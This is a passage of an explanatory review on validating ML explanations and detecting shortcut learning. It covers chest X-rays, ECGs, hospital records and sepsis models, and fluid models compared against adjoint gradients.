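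SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on both scores. SHAP did extremely well on the tag, which is small enough for SHAP's patches to cover completely, but was weak on the vertical lines. Attri-Net had the best balance across the three artefacts and was the only method whose maps showed the lines recognisably. The gradient methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation gave the artefact similar scores whether or not the network had learned to rely on it, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

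The comparison between the two best methods isn't quite fair, because SHAP explained the ResNet50's predictions and Attri-Net explained its own. SHAP tended to highlight only the artefact, while Attri-Net also highlighted features related to the enlarged heart. Sun and colleagues suggest this may be because the two networks reached their decisions differently.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

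Calculating confounder sensitivity requires knowing where the artefact is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who don't know there is an artefact to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In the altered training sets, the images in one class had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a network as relying on one of these artefacts if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. For a network to count as normal, the figure had to be below 10% for every artefact and class.

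For the tag, they compared each heat map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average scores for plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

| Images and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
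|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees, relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The methods highlight the tag whether or not the network relies on it. For plain gradients on dog pictures, the normal network's maps look more like the tag-only map. Treating a highlighted tag as proof of a shortcut would therefore raise many false alarms. But none of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

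Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network on images without a tag, because an unsuspecting user might see only those. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the networks' maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The researchers conclude that such maps would not alert anyone. This is plausible even for the three methods with low similarity, because a person checking one network usually has no normal version to compare it with, and a map that looks different doesn't point to a tag that isn't in the image.

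Two other types of explanation also require the user to think of the tag first. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. Influence functions returned tagged training images when the input had a tag.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely wouldn't recommend) to 5 (definitely would). One group received a warning about possible artefacts. Without the warning, the median rating for a network that relied on an artefact was 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, and 4 with no explanation. With the warning, the median fell to 2 only for TCAV users. The explanations made people somewhat more doubtful,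 but not enough to reject the network. Influence functions made unwarned users just as doubtful about a normal network.

The results of Adebayo and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues are largely compatible. Both teams found that guided backpropagation, the only method they both tested, highlights artefacts that the network ignores. SHAP and Attri-Net may well be better than the methods Adebayo and colleagues used. The conflict is over how widely the good results apply. Sun and colleagues call SHAP and Attri-Net suitable for finding false reliance on a shortcut, but nobody in their study had to notice one unaided, and they want to test this with people next. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) does dispute the pessimistic conclusion directly, arguing that some explanations of trained networks may reveal unknown shortcuts.

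Anatomy helps with part of this problem. An investigator who knows that nothing outside the chest should matter doesn't have to think of hospital tags in advance, and only has to notice when an explanation highlights something out there. The images still have to contain the artefact, and the explanation method must not highlight tags indiscriminately. Investigators can catch false alarms by editing the image to check whether the highlighted feature affects the prediction, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

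### Taking the lungs out of the picture

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, applied the anatomical law without depending on heat maps. A network that diagnoses lung disease from the lungs should fail when they are missing. The researchers took 93,203 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with labels for five conditions, and trained networks on five versions of them:

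- the full images;
- images with the lungs blacked out along their outline;
- images with a whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out;
- images showing only the lungs;
- images showing only the rectangle.

The rectangle is needed because a lung-shaped hole still gives away the shape of the lungs and leaves the heart visible between them.

Even the networks given only the part of the image outside the rectangle did well, with their lowest AUC, 0.74, on pneumonia. A logistic regression that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUC of 0.60 on pneumonia, so the networks must have used more information from the edges of the image than those three facts.

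This shows that a network can predict the label from the wrong part of the image, but not that an ordinary network does so. To test that, Sourget and colleagues took the networks trained on full images and ran them on the masked ones. For all five conditions, these networks did better on images with the lungs hidden than on images showing only the lungs. On the lung-only images, they were near or below chance for pneumonia, effusion and atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung). The unfamiliar black background may explain some of this. Accuracy recovered considerably when the rectangle around the lungs was visible, which could mean that the networks use structures next to the lungs.

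To rule out legitimate signs of disease outside the mask, the researchers asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read a sample of the images. In those without lungs, the resident found only 2 of 35 cases, one of which was an enlarged heart still visible in the gap. The networks' success therefore didn't come from signs that a trained reader would recognise. Most of their success was also specific to PadChest. On an American collection, the networks trained without the rectangle had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for those trained on full images.

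Sourget and colleagues also made heat maps, choosing SHAP because of Sun and colleagues' results. For cardiomegaly, the maps showed that a network used pacemakers as well as the heart. Pacemakers are more common in people with enlarged hearts but don't cause the enlargement. A network that relies on them may be accurate at many hospitals but still be of little help, since a patient with a pacemaker is presumably already seeing a heart specialist. Masking would not have singled out the pacemaker, because it measures only how accurate the network remains without a region. But in images without lungs, the SHAP maps highlighted areas at the edges for no reason the researchers could see, and for those images the change in accuracy was more informative.

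### Shortcuts inside the right tissue

A network can pass both masking and heat-map checks while using the wrong feature of the right region. Sourget and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma in these from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 with the disc removed, roughly as one would hope. But doctors look at the disc's proportions, and its size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0, so the network was evidently sensitive to size. The black surroundings make the size unusually easy to detect, so a network trained on full photographs may depend on it less.

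Image texture is a different case because it covers the whole image. In *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect pancreatic cancer in CT scans. The healthy scans came from Philips and Siemens machines and the cancer scans from General Electric machines. The AUC was 0.95 with the full scans, 0.97 with the pancreas cut out and only 0.82 with the pancreas alone. The team then subtracted neighbouring slices from each other and kept patches with no visible anatomy, which left little except scanner noise. A network trained on these noise images had an AUC of 0.98. Each held-out set contained 17 scans, but chance seems unlikely to explain such a high AUC on images without a pancreas.

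Scanner noise covers the pancreas, as it does the lungs in a chest X-ray, so a heat map centred on the correct organ could come from a network that has learned to recognise the scanner. Removing the organ exposes this shortcut because the same noise remains in the rest of the image. Masking therefore has a clear advantage over heat maps for shortcuts spread across the image, but not for those confined to the organ, such as the size of the optic disc.

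Heat maps are more useful for finding shortcuts spread across an image when researchers compare many of them. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, extended Reveal2Revise, a procedure for finding shortcuts and then training the model not to use them. In one test, they brightened some CheXpert images with cardiomegaly, creating an artefact with no specific location. Grouping the images by how much individual pixels and internal features contributed to each prediction made the brightened images easy to detect. Grouping the internal features instead of the images did not show the problem clearly.

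Such groups show only that the network treats some images differently. An expert still has to decide whether the difference is medically sound, and a shortcut the network uses for most images in a class may not stand out. Pahde and colleagues had also added the brightness themselves, so they knew what to look for.

To correct the network, they found a direction in its internal activations that separated images with the artefact from those without, and fine-tuned the network with a penalty for being sensitive to changes in that direction. (Training a network to ignore a marked region was not an option here, since brightness has no region.) They measured accuracy on clean images and on images with the artefact added to every class:

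| Planted artefact | Clean, before | Clean, after | With artefact, before | With artefact, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, chest X-rays | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Timestamp, images of the gut | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Dark microscope-like border, skin images | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.76 |

The low accuracy before correction is good evidence that the networks relied on the artefacts, and this evidence doesn't depend on any heat map. But somebody had to identify the artefact before building the test, as in DeGrave and colleagues' audit.

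A patient's age, sex and body size are harder to add or remove because they affect the whole image, including the lungs. *RoentMod* lists them among the established shortcuts in chest X-rays, along with site markers and medical devices. When Harkness and colleagues cropped the X-rays to the area around the lungs, one of their best networks still detected 75% of COVID-19 cases in men but only 62% in women. Cropping didn't remove this difference, whatever its cause.

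### Knee X-rays that predict beer drinking

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans, which nothing in the images should explain. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. They linked these results to several confounding variables and found that preprocessing the X-rays was not enough to remove the image features responsible.

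The correlation may be real. If men drink more beer than women and have larger knees, then bone size carries some information about beer drinking. A heat map would highlight the joint, where a radiologist would expect it, so the network would pass a check on location. The problem is recognizable from the label, because avoiding beer could not plausibly leave a visible mark on the knee. If the label had been future knee pain, a network using the same features could have been mistaken for a medical discovery.

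## Heart recordings and patient records checked against physiology and time order

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as voltage curves, and each heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves. The small P wave appears when the upper chambers activate. The tall, narrow QRS complex, which peaks at the R wave, follows when the lower chambers activate, and the T wave appears as they recover. A standard recording has twelve curves, called leads, which show the heart's activity from different directions. Leads V1 to V6 come from electrodes on the chest.

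For many diagnoses, medical guidelines specify which part of the heart recording matters, so the domain law is more precise than "the signs of pneumonia are in the lungs".

| Diagnosis | Main sign | Leads |
|---|---|---|
| Atrioventricular (AV) block, a delay between upper and lower chambers | More than 200 ms from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex (the PR interval) | I, or any lead with a clear P wave |
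| Ischaemia, a poor blood supply to the heart muscle | A raised or lowered ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave | Mostly V1–V6 |
| Right bundle branch block | QRS complex longer than 120 ms and M-shaped | V1–V2 |
| Left bundle branch block | QRS complex longer than 120 ms, with a broad, notched R wave | V5–V6 |
| Old heart attack | Abnormal Q waves, the dip before the R wave | V1–V3 (front wall); II, III and aVF (lower wall) |

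### Attributions on the waves of a heartbeat

Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, first tried the explanation methods on a task where the correct explanation is fairly obvious. They trained a shallow and a deep network to measure the height of the P, R or T wave in each lead. A network that measures the T wave, for example, should depend mainly on the T wave. Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, all tended to put the most attribution on the R wave, even when the network was measuring another wave. Only saliency peaked at the correct wave for all three waves and both networks. The networks may have used the R wave to locate the other waves, so some attribution there could be sound, but it's hard to see why it should exceed the attribution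 on the wave being measured.

Wagner and colleagues used saliency maps to examine networks that made diagnoses from ECGs in PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 recordings. They averaged the maps over the 100 highest-scoring recordings for each diagnosis. For old heart attacks in the lower wall, the attribution was on the Q wave in leads II, III, aVF and aVL. For those in the front wall, it was almost entirely in leads V1 and V2, between the start of the QRS complex and the R peak. Apart from aVL, both results agree well with the guidelines.

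A map can show that the QRS complex matters but not that its width does, so the team used the concept-based method TCAV. A QRS complex longer than 120 ms consistently raised the score for left bundle branch block in both networks. Being female consistently raised the score for a normal ECG, at least partly because the share of normal recordings differs between the sexes. The networks received only the voltage curves, so they must have inferred sex from the waves, which a check on location can't detect.

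This agreement is limited evidence, because cardiologists assigned the labels using much the same rules. A network that matches the rules has learned how its annotators labelled recordings, including their mistakes. When Wagner and colleagues grouped the saliency maps for one type of front-wall heart attack, they found a milder group in which women were over-represented. They examined ten of the women's recordings and concluded that these were normal variants by modern standards. Although the group's recordings were labelled as heart attacks, the shallow network had given them an average probability of 0.41 for a normal ECG and 0.27 for a front-wall heart attack.

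### Thirteen explanations of the same network

Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, compared 13 attribution methods on four networks trained on PTB-XL, one for each of the first four diagnoses in the table above. The networks had AUCs between 0.93 and 0.99. Two cardiologists marked the relevant segment of the heartbeat for each diagnosis, and the team calculated how much of the positive attribution fell inside it:

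$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{b,l,t} M_t\, R^+_{b,l,t}}{\sum_{b,l,t} R^+_{b,l,t}}.$$

Here $R^+$ is the positive attribution at time $t$ in lead $l$ of beat $b$, and $M_t$ is 1 inside the segment and 0 outside. The table shows the percentage coverage for six of the methods and for random scores.

| Method | AV block (PR interval) | Ischaemia (ST segment) | Right bundle branch block (QRS) | Left bundle branch block (QRS) |
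|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 71.4 | 63.8 | 87.0 | 75.3 |
| Gradient | 64.0 | 32.8 | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| Gradient times input | 56.9 | 47.7 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 29.0 | 96.2 | 80.6 |
| DeepSHAP | 58.3 | 14.7 | 91.1 | 93.6 |
| LRP-ε | 50.4 | 4.6 | 97.0 | 93.9 |
| Random scores | 34.0 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 31.9 |

Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random scores on at least one diagnosis. Most of them did well on the bundle branch blocks, whose signs lie in the tallest part of the curve, and badly on ischaemia, whose sign lies in a nearly flat part.

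The formula for integrated gradients explains much of this. With a flat line as the baseline, each point's score is its voltage times an average gradient. If the R wave reaches 1 mV, the ST segment is off by 0.1 mV, and the average gradients are equal, the R wave gets ten times the score. The effect is even clearer for AV block, which appears as a delay during which the voltage is mostly close to zero. The SIGN variants replace the input value with +1 or −1, which removes the effect of its size.

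Integrated gradients is still correct here, because a nearly flat segment does contribute little relative to a flat line, just as mass contributed nothing in the falling-body example when the baseline had the same mass. But the scores don't show whether a change in the ST segment would affect the network's output, which is what the cardiologist wants to know. *CardioLoom* (2026) still uses an all-zero ECG as the baseline when it applies integrated gradients to a large ECG model. It checks that the attributions add up to the change in the output. That tests the arithmetic, but attributions dominated by tall waves would also pass.

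As Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge, coverage measures plausibility, because it measures agreement with the guidelines. The high scores of LRP-ε with SIGN therefore do not show that it describes the networks best. The disagreement between methods is more informative, since for the same network and recordings, one version of LRP would suggest that the network relies on the ST segment and another that the network ignores it. Altering the segment and watching the output might show which is right, but Gumpfer and colleagues avoided such tests because an altered ECG may be unlike any real one.

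Their results also qualify Wagner and colleagues' preference for saliency, because plain gradients fell below chance on the ST segment. Wagner and colleagues mapped attributions only for diagnoses whose main signs are in the QRS complex, where nearly every method does well. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) cites another study in which SHAP and LIME agreed strongly with cardiologists' criteria for conduction abnormalities, a category that includes the bundle branch blocks. Such agreement is weak evidence that a method would also work for ischaemia.

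### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

Hospital records supply inputs such as age, blood values and previous illnesses, and physiology often determines the sign of an input's effect. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known violation. A project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

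Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia patients, but the rule matched the data. The project's doctors explained that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients overall. Caruana recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought carefully and said the pattern was probably real.

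Some invented numbers show how both statements can be true. Suppose that 20% of asthmatics die with ordinary care and 8% with intensive care, compared with 12% and 5% of other patients. Asthma is then more dangerous with either kind of care. But if 90% of asthmatics and 10% of the others receive intensive care, the overall death rates are

$$0.9 \times 8\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 9.2\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 5\% + 0.9 \times 12\% = 11.3\%.$$

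A model whose inputs include asthma but not the care asthmatics received will correctly predict fewer deaths among them. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, asthmatics would lose the care that had kept them alive.

The project's researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

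Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. It has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $g$ converts the probability of death to log odds, each $f_j$ is a curve for one input, and a few terms $f_{ij}$ cover pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It again gave asthma a negative effect, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

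The curves are the model itself, so the wrong sign can't come from an unfaithful explanation. But the physiological law may not apply to the model's task. The law describes how asthma affects patients who receive the same care, while the model predicts deaths under the care that patients actually received. In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. Checking the model against physiology therefore raises a false alarm if insurers use it, but correctly flags a problem if it guides treatment.

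Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. With the term deleted, the model treats asthmatics as average patients and still understates their risk without intensive care. An expert who redraws it must supply a number that the data can't provide if almost every asthmatic received intensive care. Removing asthma from the data and retraining could be worse, because correlated inputs such as wheezing might take over part of its effect and make the problem harder to see.

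### The hour of a blood test

In the pneumonia data, some blood values are zero because nobody measured them. For one kidney-related test, the model predicted a lower risk for patients who had not been tested, which suggests that doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked healthy. Whether a patient was tested can therefore be informative even without the result.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 laboratory tests using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that having had a test, whatever the result, was associated with survival about three years later for 233 of the tests. For most of these, tested patients were less likely to survive. The exceptions included cholesterol and other tests typical of routine check-ups.

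They then compared each test's result with its timing, which included the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, at least one of the two improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of them. White blood cell counts show why:

| White blood cell count | Three-year survival |
|---|---|
| Normal, taken at 4 am | 85.4% |
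| Abnormally low, taken at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high, taken at 4 pm | 91.4% |

Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Early-morning tests are also more common among patients staying in hospital, but this explained only part of the association.

The hour of a blood test doesn't affect the patient's health, so a model that relies on it would fail a check based on physiology. The hour still helps with prediction, and Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers should model it explicitly instead of treating it as noise. But if hospital routines changed, for example if a ward moved its routine tests from the afternoon to 4 am, a model that relies on the hour could rate the same patients as sicker.

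Hospital routines can also create patterns that look biological. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes how researchers first attributed a daily cycle in the glucose levels of critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of the cycle arose because staff tested sicker patients more often. A model that relied on this cycle would have seemed physiologically sound and could have wrongly passed a check against known physiology.

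### What the time-order rule catches

Records allow another check that requires no physiology. An input recorded after the outcome must receive no attribution. If $a_i$ is the time at which input $i$ became available, $T$ is the time of the outcome and $\phi_i$ is the attribution, then

$$a_i > T \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i = 0.$$

For a model that gives warnings, the deadline is the time of the prediction, which should come before $T$. The attribution method also matters, since observational SHAP can give a late entry a nonzero score even if the model ignores it.

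Consider sepsis, in which an infection causes organs to fail. Suppose that a hospital's records for one patient contain these entries:

| Time | Entry | Verdict if the model relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | A nurse records a fever | Pass |
| 09:10 | A doctor orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood | Pass |
| 09:15 | The doctor orders an antibiotic | Pass |
| 10:00 | A blood test shows kidney failure, and the patient meets the sepsis criteria | This is the outcome |
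| Two days later | The laboratory reports bacteria in the culture | Fail |

The rule catches the culture result, which would make a model look excellent in testing but would not be available when a doctor needed the prediction. This works only if the database records when the result arrived. If the result is stored in the same row as the order, with the order's time of 09:10, it will pass the check.

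The antibiotic order passes the time-order check because it comes 45 minutes before the label. Suppose a model computes the log odds of sepsis as −4, plus 1 for a fever and 2.5 for an antibiotic order. At 09:00, with only the fever recorded, the patient's estimated risk is about 5%. The antibiotic order at 09:15 raises it to 38%. If the alarm threshold is 20%, the alarm sounds 45 minutes before the label and counts as a success. But the antibiotic didn't cause the sepsis. The doctor ordered it because they already suspected an infection, so the alarm only repeats the doctor's own suspicion.

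A sign check would flag this model because antibiotics treat infections and shouldn't raise the risk of sepsis. This is the same problem as in the asthma example, except that the input is the treatment itself. The flag is useful if the model is meant to work as an alarm, but the antibiotic order is a good predictor for someone who only wants to estimate how many patients will meet the criteria.

The definition of sepsis also complicates the check. When researchers apply the widely used Sepsis-3 criteria to records, they count a patient as having a suspected infection only if someone took a culture and gave antibiotics within a certain period. Treatment is therefore part of the label, and an untreated patient cannot count as a case. The time of onset depends on the definition too. The antibiotic order at 09:15 passes the rule if onset is the moment when all the criteria are met, but fails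 if onset is the first culture or antibiotic, at 09:10.

### Sepsis alarms that follow the doctor

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much this matters for a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software. The model was in wide use in US hospitals and updated each patient's score every 20 minutes. The researchers used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and calculated the AUC from progressively earlier predictions:

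| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Only those before the first blood culture order | 0.53 |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |

Signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

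The drop from 0.87 to 0.62 comes from excluding scores that the time-order rule would reject. The further drop to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, comes from excluding scores that satisfy the rule but follow the doctor's first response. Early scores also rest on less data, so clinicians' suspicion of sepsis may not account for the whole decline. Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote the study, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that the team suspected some of the model's data encoded that suspicion. The model's inputs included antibiotics. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

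Kamran and colleagues did this without attributions. They removed part of the evidence and measured how accurate the predictions still were, as did the researchers who hid the lungs in chest X-rays. The method shows whether predictions come early enough to be useful, but not which inputs they rely on.

Epic's second version does better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. The new model therefore seems to rely much less on doctors' visible reactions. However, its alarms were already active, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that define a case, which would inflate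 its measured accuracy.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by running the second version silently in Boston. For Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89, and it didn't fall when they kept only predictions made before cultures or antibiotics. But they had defined Sepsis-3 onset as the first culture or antibiotic, so this cut-off excluded few additional predictions. The AUC fell to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order. However, a measure of precision that depends on sepsis prevalence rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so the mix of patients had probably changed too, which makes the drop in AUC hard to interpret.

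Even the first order comes some time after suspicion begins. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Nurses may also measure a worrying patient's pulse more often before any doctor orders a test. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which more frequent recording of vital signs was associated with a higher risk of cardiac arrest. A model could learn from how often these measurements are taken and still satisfy both the time-order rule and the stricter cut-off at the first order.

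## Chaotic and convecting fluids whose correct gradients can be computed

Researchers have good reason to expect from physiology that antibiotics don't raise the risk of sepsis, but they can't derive how much antibiotics should lower it. Fluids allow a stricter check. When scientists know a fluid's equations exactly, a program can use them to compute how much a slight change in any part of the starting state should change any part of the forecast. This gradient is a reference sensitivity, computed without the neural network. Researchers can compare it number by number with the gradients of a network that forecasts the same fluid.

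### How an adjoint model works

A simulation advances a fluid in small time steps. Let $\mathbf{x}_k$ be the state after $k$ steps, meaning the list of all temperatures and velocities, and let $F$ be the rule for one step, so that $\mathbf{x}_{k+1} = F(\mathbf{x}_k)$. A small change $\delta\mathbf{x}_k$ in the state then becomes approximately

$$\delta\mathbf{x}_{k+1} = J_k\,\delta\mathbf{x}_k,$$

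where $J_k$ is the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every new value with respect to every old one. Over $n$ steps the Jacobians multiply:

$$\delta\mathbf{x}_n = M\,\delta\mathbf{x}_0, \qquad M = J_{n-1}\cdots J_1 J_0.$$

A program that carries a change forward in this way is called a tangent-linear model. One run shows how a change in one input affects every output, so finding how 25,000 inputs affect a single output would take 25,000 runs.

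An adjoint model works backwards. Let $s(\mathbf{x}_n)$ be one number of interest, such as the final temperature at some place. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_0} s = M^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_n} s = J_0^{\mathsf T} J_1^{\mathsf T} \cdots J_{n-1}^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_n} s.$$

The program first runs the simulation forwards, because the Jacobians depend on the states along the way. It then takes the gradient of $s$ at the final time and multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian of each step in turn, from the last to the first. One backward run gives the sensitivity of $s$ to every initial value, which is why Errico (1997), in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, recommends it over perturbing a simulation repeatedly. The result is a first-order approximation, so it holds only for small changes (AMS Glossary, *Adjoint model*).

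A neural network is also a chain of steps, with layers in place of time steps. Backpropagation multiplies by the transposed Jacobians of the layers, from last to first. Developers normally use it to adjust the weights, but continuing it down to the input gives the gradient that saliency maps display. If the network has learned the physics, the product of its Jacobians should match the simulation's, because both relate the same initial values to the same forecast. The layers needn't correspond to the time steps. Software for training networks can also differentiate a conventional simulation, without anyone having to write an adjoint model by hand. *4D-Var using Hessian approximation and backpropagation* (2024) takes this approach.

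### The Lorenz equations

In 1963 Edward Lorenz reduced convection, in which warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks, to three equations:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z.$$

The usual values are $\sigma = 10$, $\rho = 28$ and $\beta = 8/3$. The system, known as Lorenz-63, is chaotic, so tiny differences between starting states grow until long forecasts are useless. Its states settle onto a butterfly-shaped set called the attractor. They circle in one lobe for a while and then cross to the other through a corridor around $x = y = 0$. Small errors matter most in this corridor because they can determine which lobe the state enters next.

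The derivatives of the right-hand sides are

$$\begin{pmatrix} -10 & 10 & 0 \\ 28 - z & -1 & -x \\ y & x & -8/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

We can compute the adjoint for two steps of length 0.01 from $(x, y, z) = (1, 2, 20)$, where each step adds 0.01 times the current rates of change. The Jacobian of a step is then the identity matrix plus 0.01 times the matrix above. To find the sensitivity of the final $x$ to the starting values, we begin with $(1, 0, 0)$. Multiplying by the transposed Jacobian of the second step gives $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$, and multiplying that by the transposed Jacobian of the first step gives $(0.818, 0.189, -0.001)$. The effect of $z$ is tiny because $z$ affects $x$ only through $y$. A network that forecast these two steps and made $x$ depend strongly on $z$ would have the wrong sensitivity, even if its forecast errors were small.

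### Three correct answers for one emulator

Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 state 0.25 time units ahead. It accounted for 99.99% of the variation in held-out data ($R^2$ = 0.9999). They explained its forecasts with seven methods and compared the explanations with the equations.

They couldn't use a single reference for all seven. In the falling-body example, the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients gave height three different scores for the same sound model, and all three were correct. The researchers therefore built one reference for each family of methods, by putting the physical matrix $M$ where the method's formula has the network's gradient. For the effect of input $i$ on output $j$, with baseline $\mathbf{x}'$, the references are:

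| Family | Methods | Physical reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Saliency | $M_{ji}(\mathbf{x})$ |
| Attribution with a built-in baseline | Input times gradient, three versions of LRP | $x_i\,M_{ji}(\mathbf{x})$ |
| Attribution with a chosen baseline | Integrated gradients, SHAP | $(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 M_{ji}(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'))\,d\alpha$ |

Only the first of these is an established quantity in meteorology. The other two are new, and the last copies the formula of integrated gradients, so it fits SHAP less exactly.

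Higgs and colleagues measured agreement at 500 states in four ways:

- sign agreement, the share of scores with the right sign, leaving out the smallest quarter of the reference values and any that are zero;
- dominant-variable accuracy, or how often a method picks the right input as the most influential (a third of the time by chance);
- rank correlation, which tests whether a method puts the three inputs in the right order;
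- magnitude correlation, which tests whether the sizes of the scores rise and fall with those of the reference.

Magnitude correlation separated the families best. It was 0.86 to 0.99 between a method and its own family's reference, except for one version of LRP, and 0.19 to 0.33 between a method and another family's reference.

The corridor between the lobes shows how a correct explanation can score so badly. The forecast is extremely sensitive to $x$ and $y$ there, so saliency gives them high scores, but their values are close to zero, so input times gradient gives them very low ones. Both methods describe the network correctly. Someone who compared input times gradient with an ordinary adjoint would wrongly conclude that the network does not use $x$ and $y$ where its forecast is most sensitive to them.

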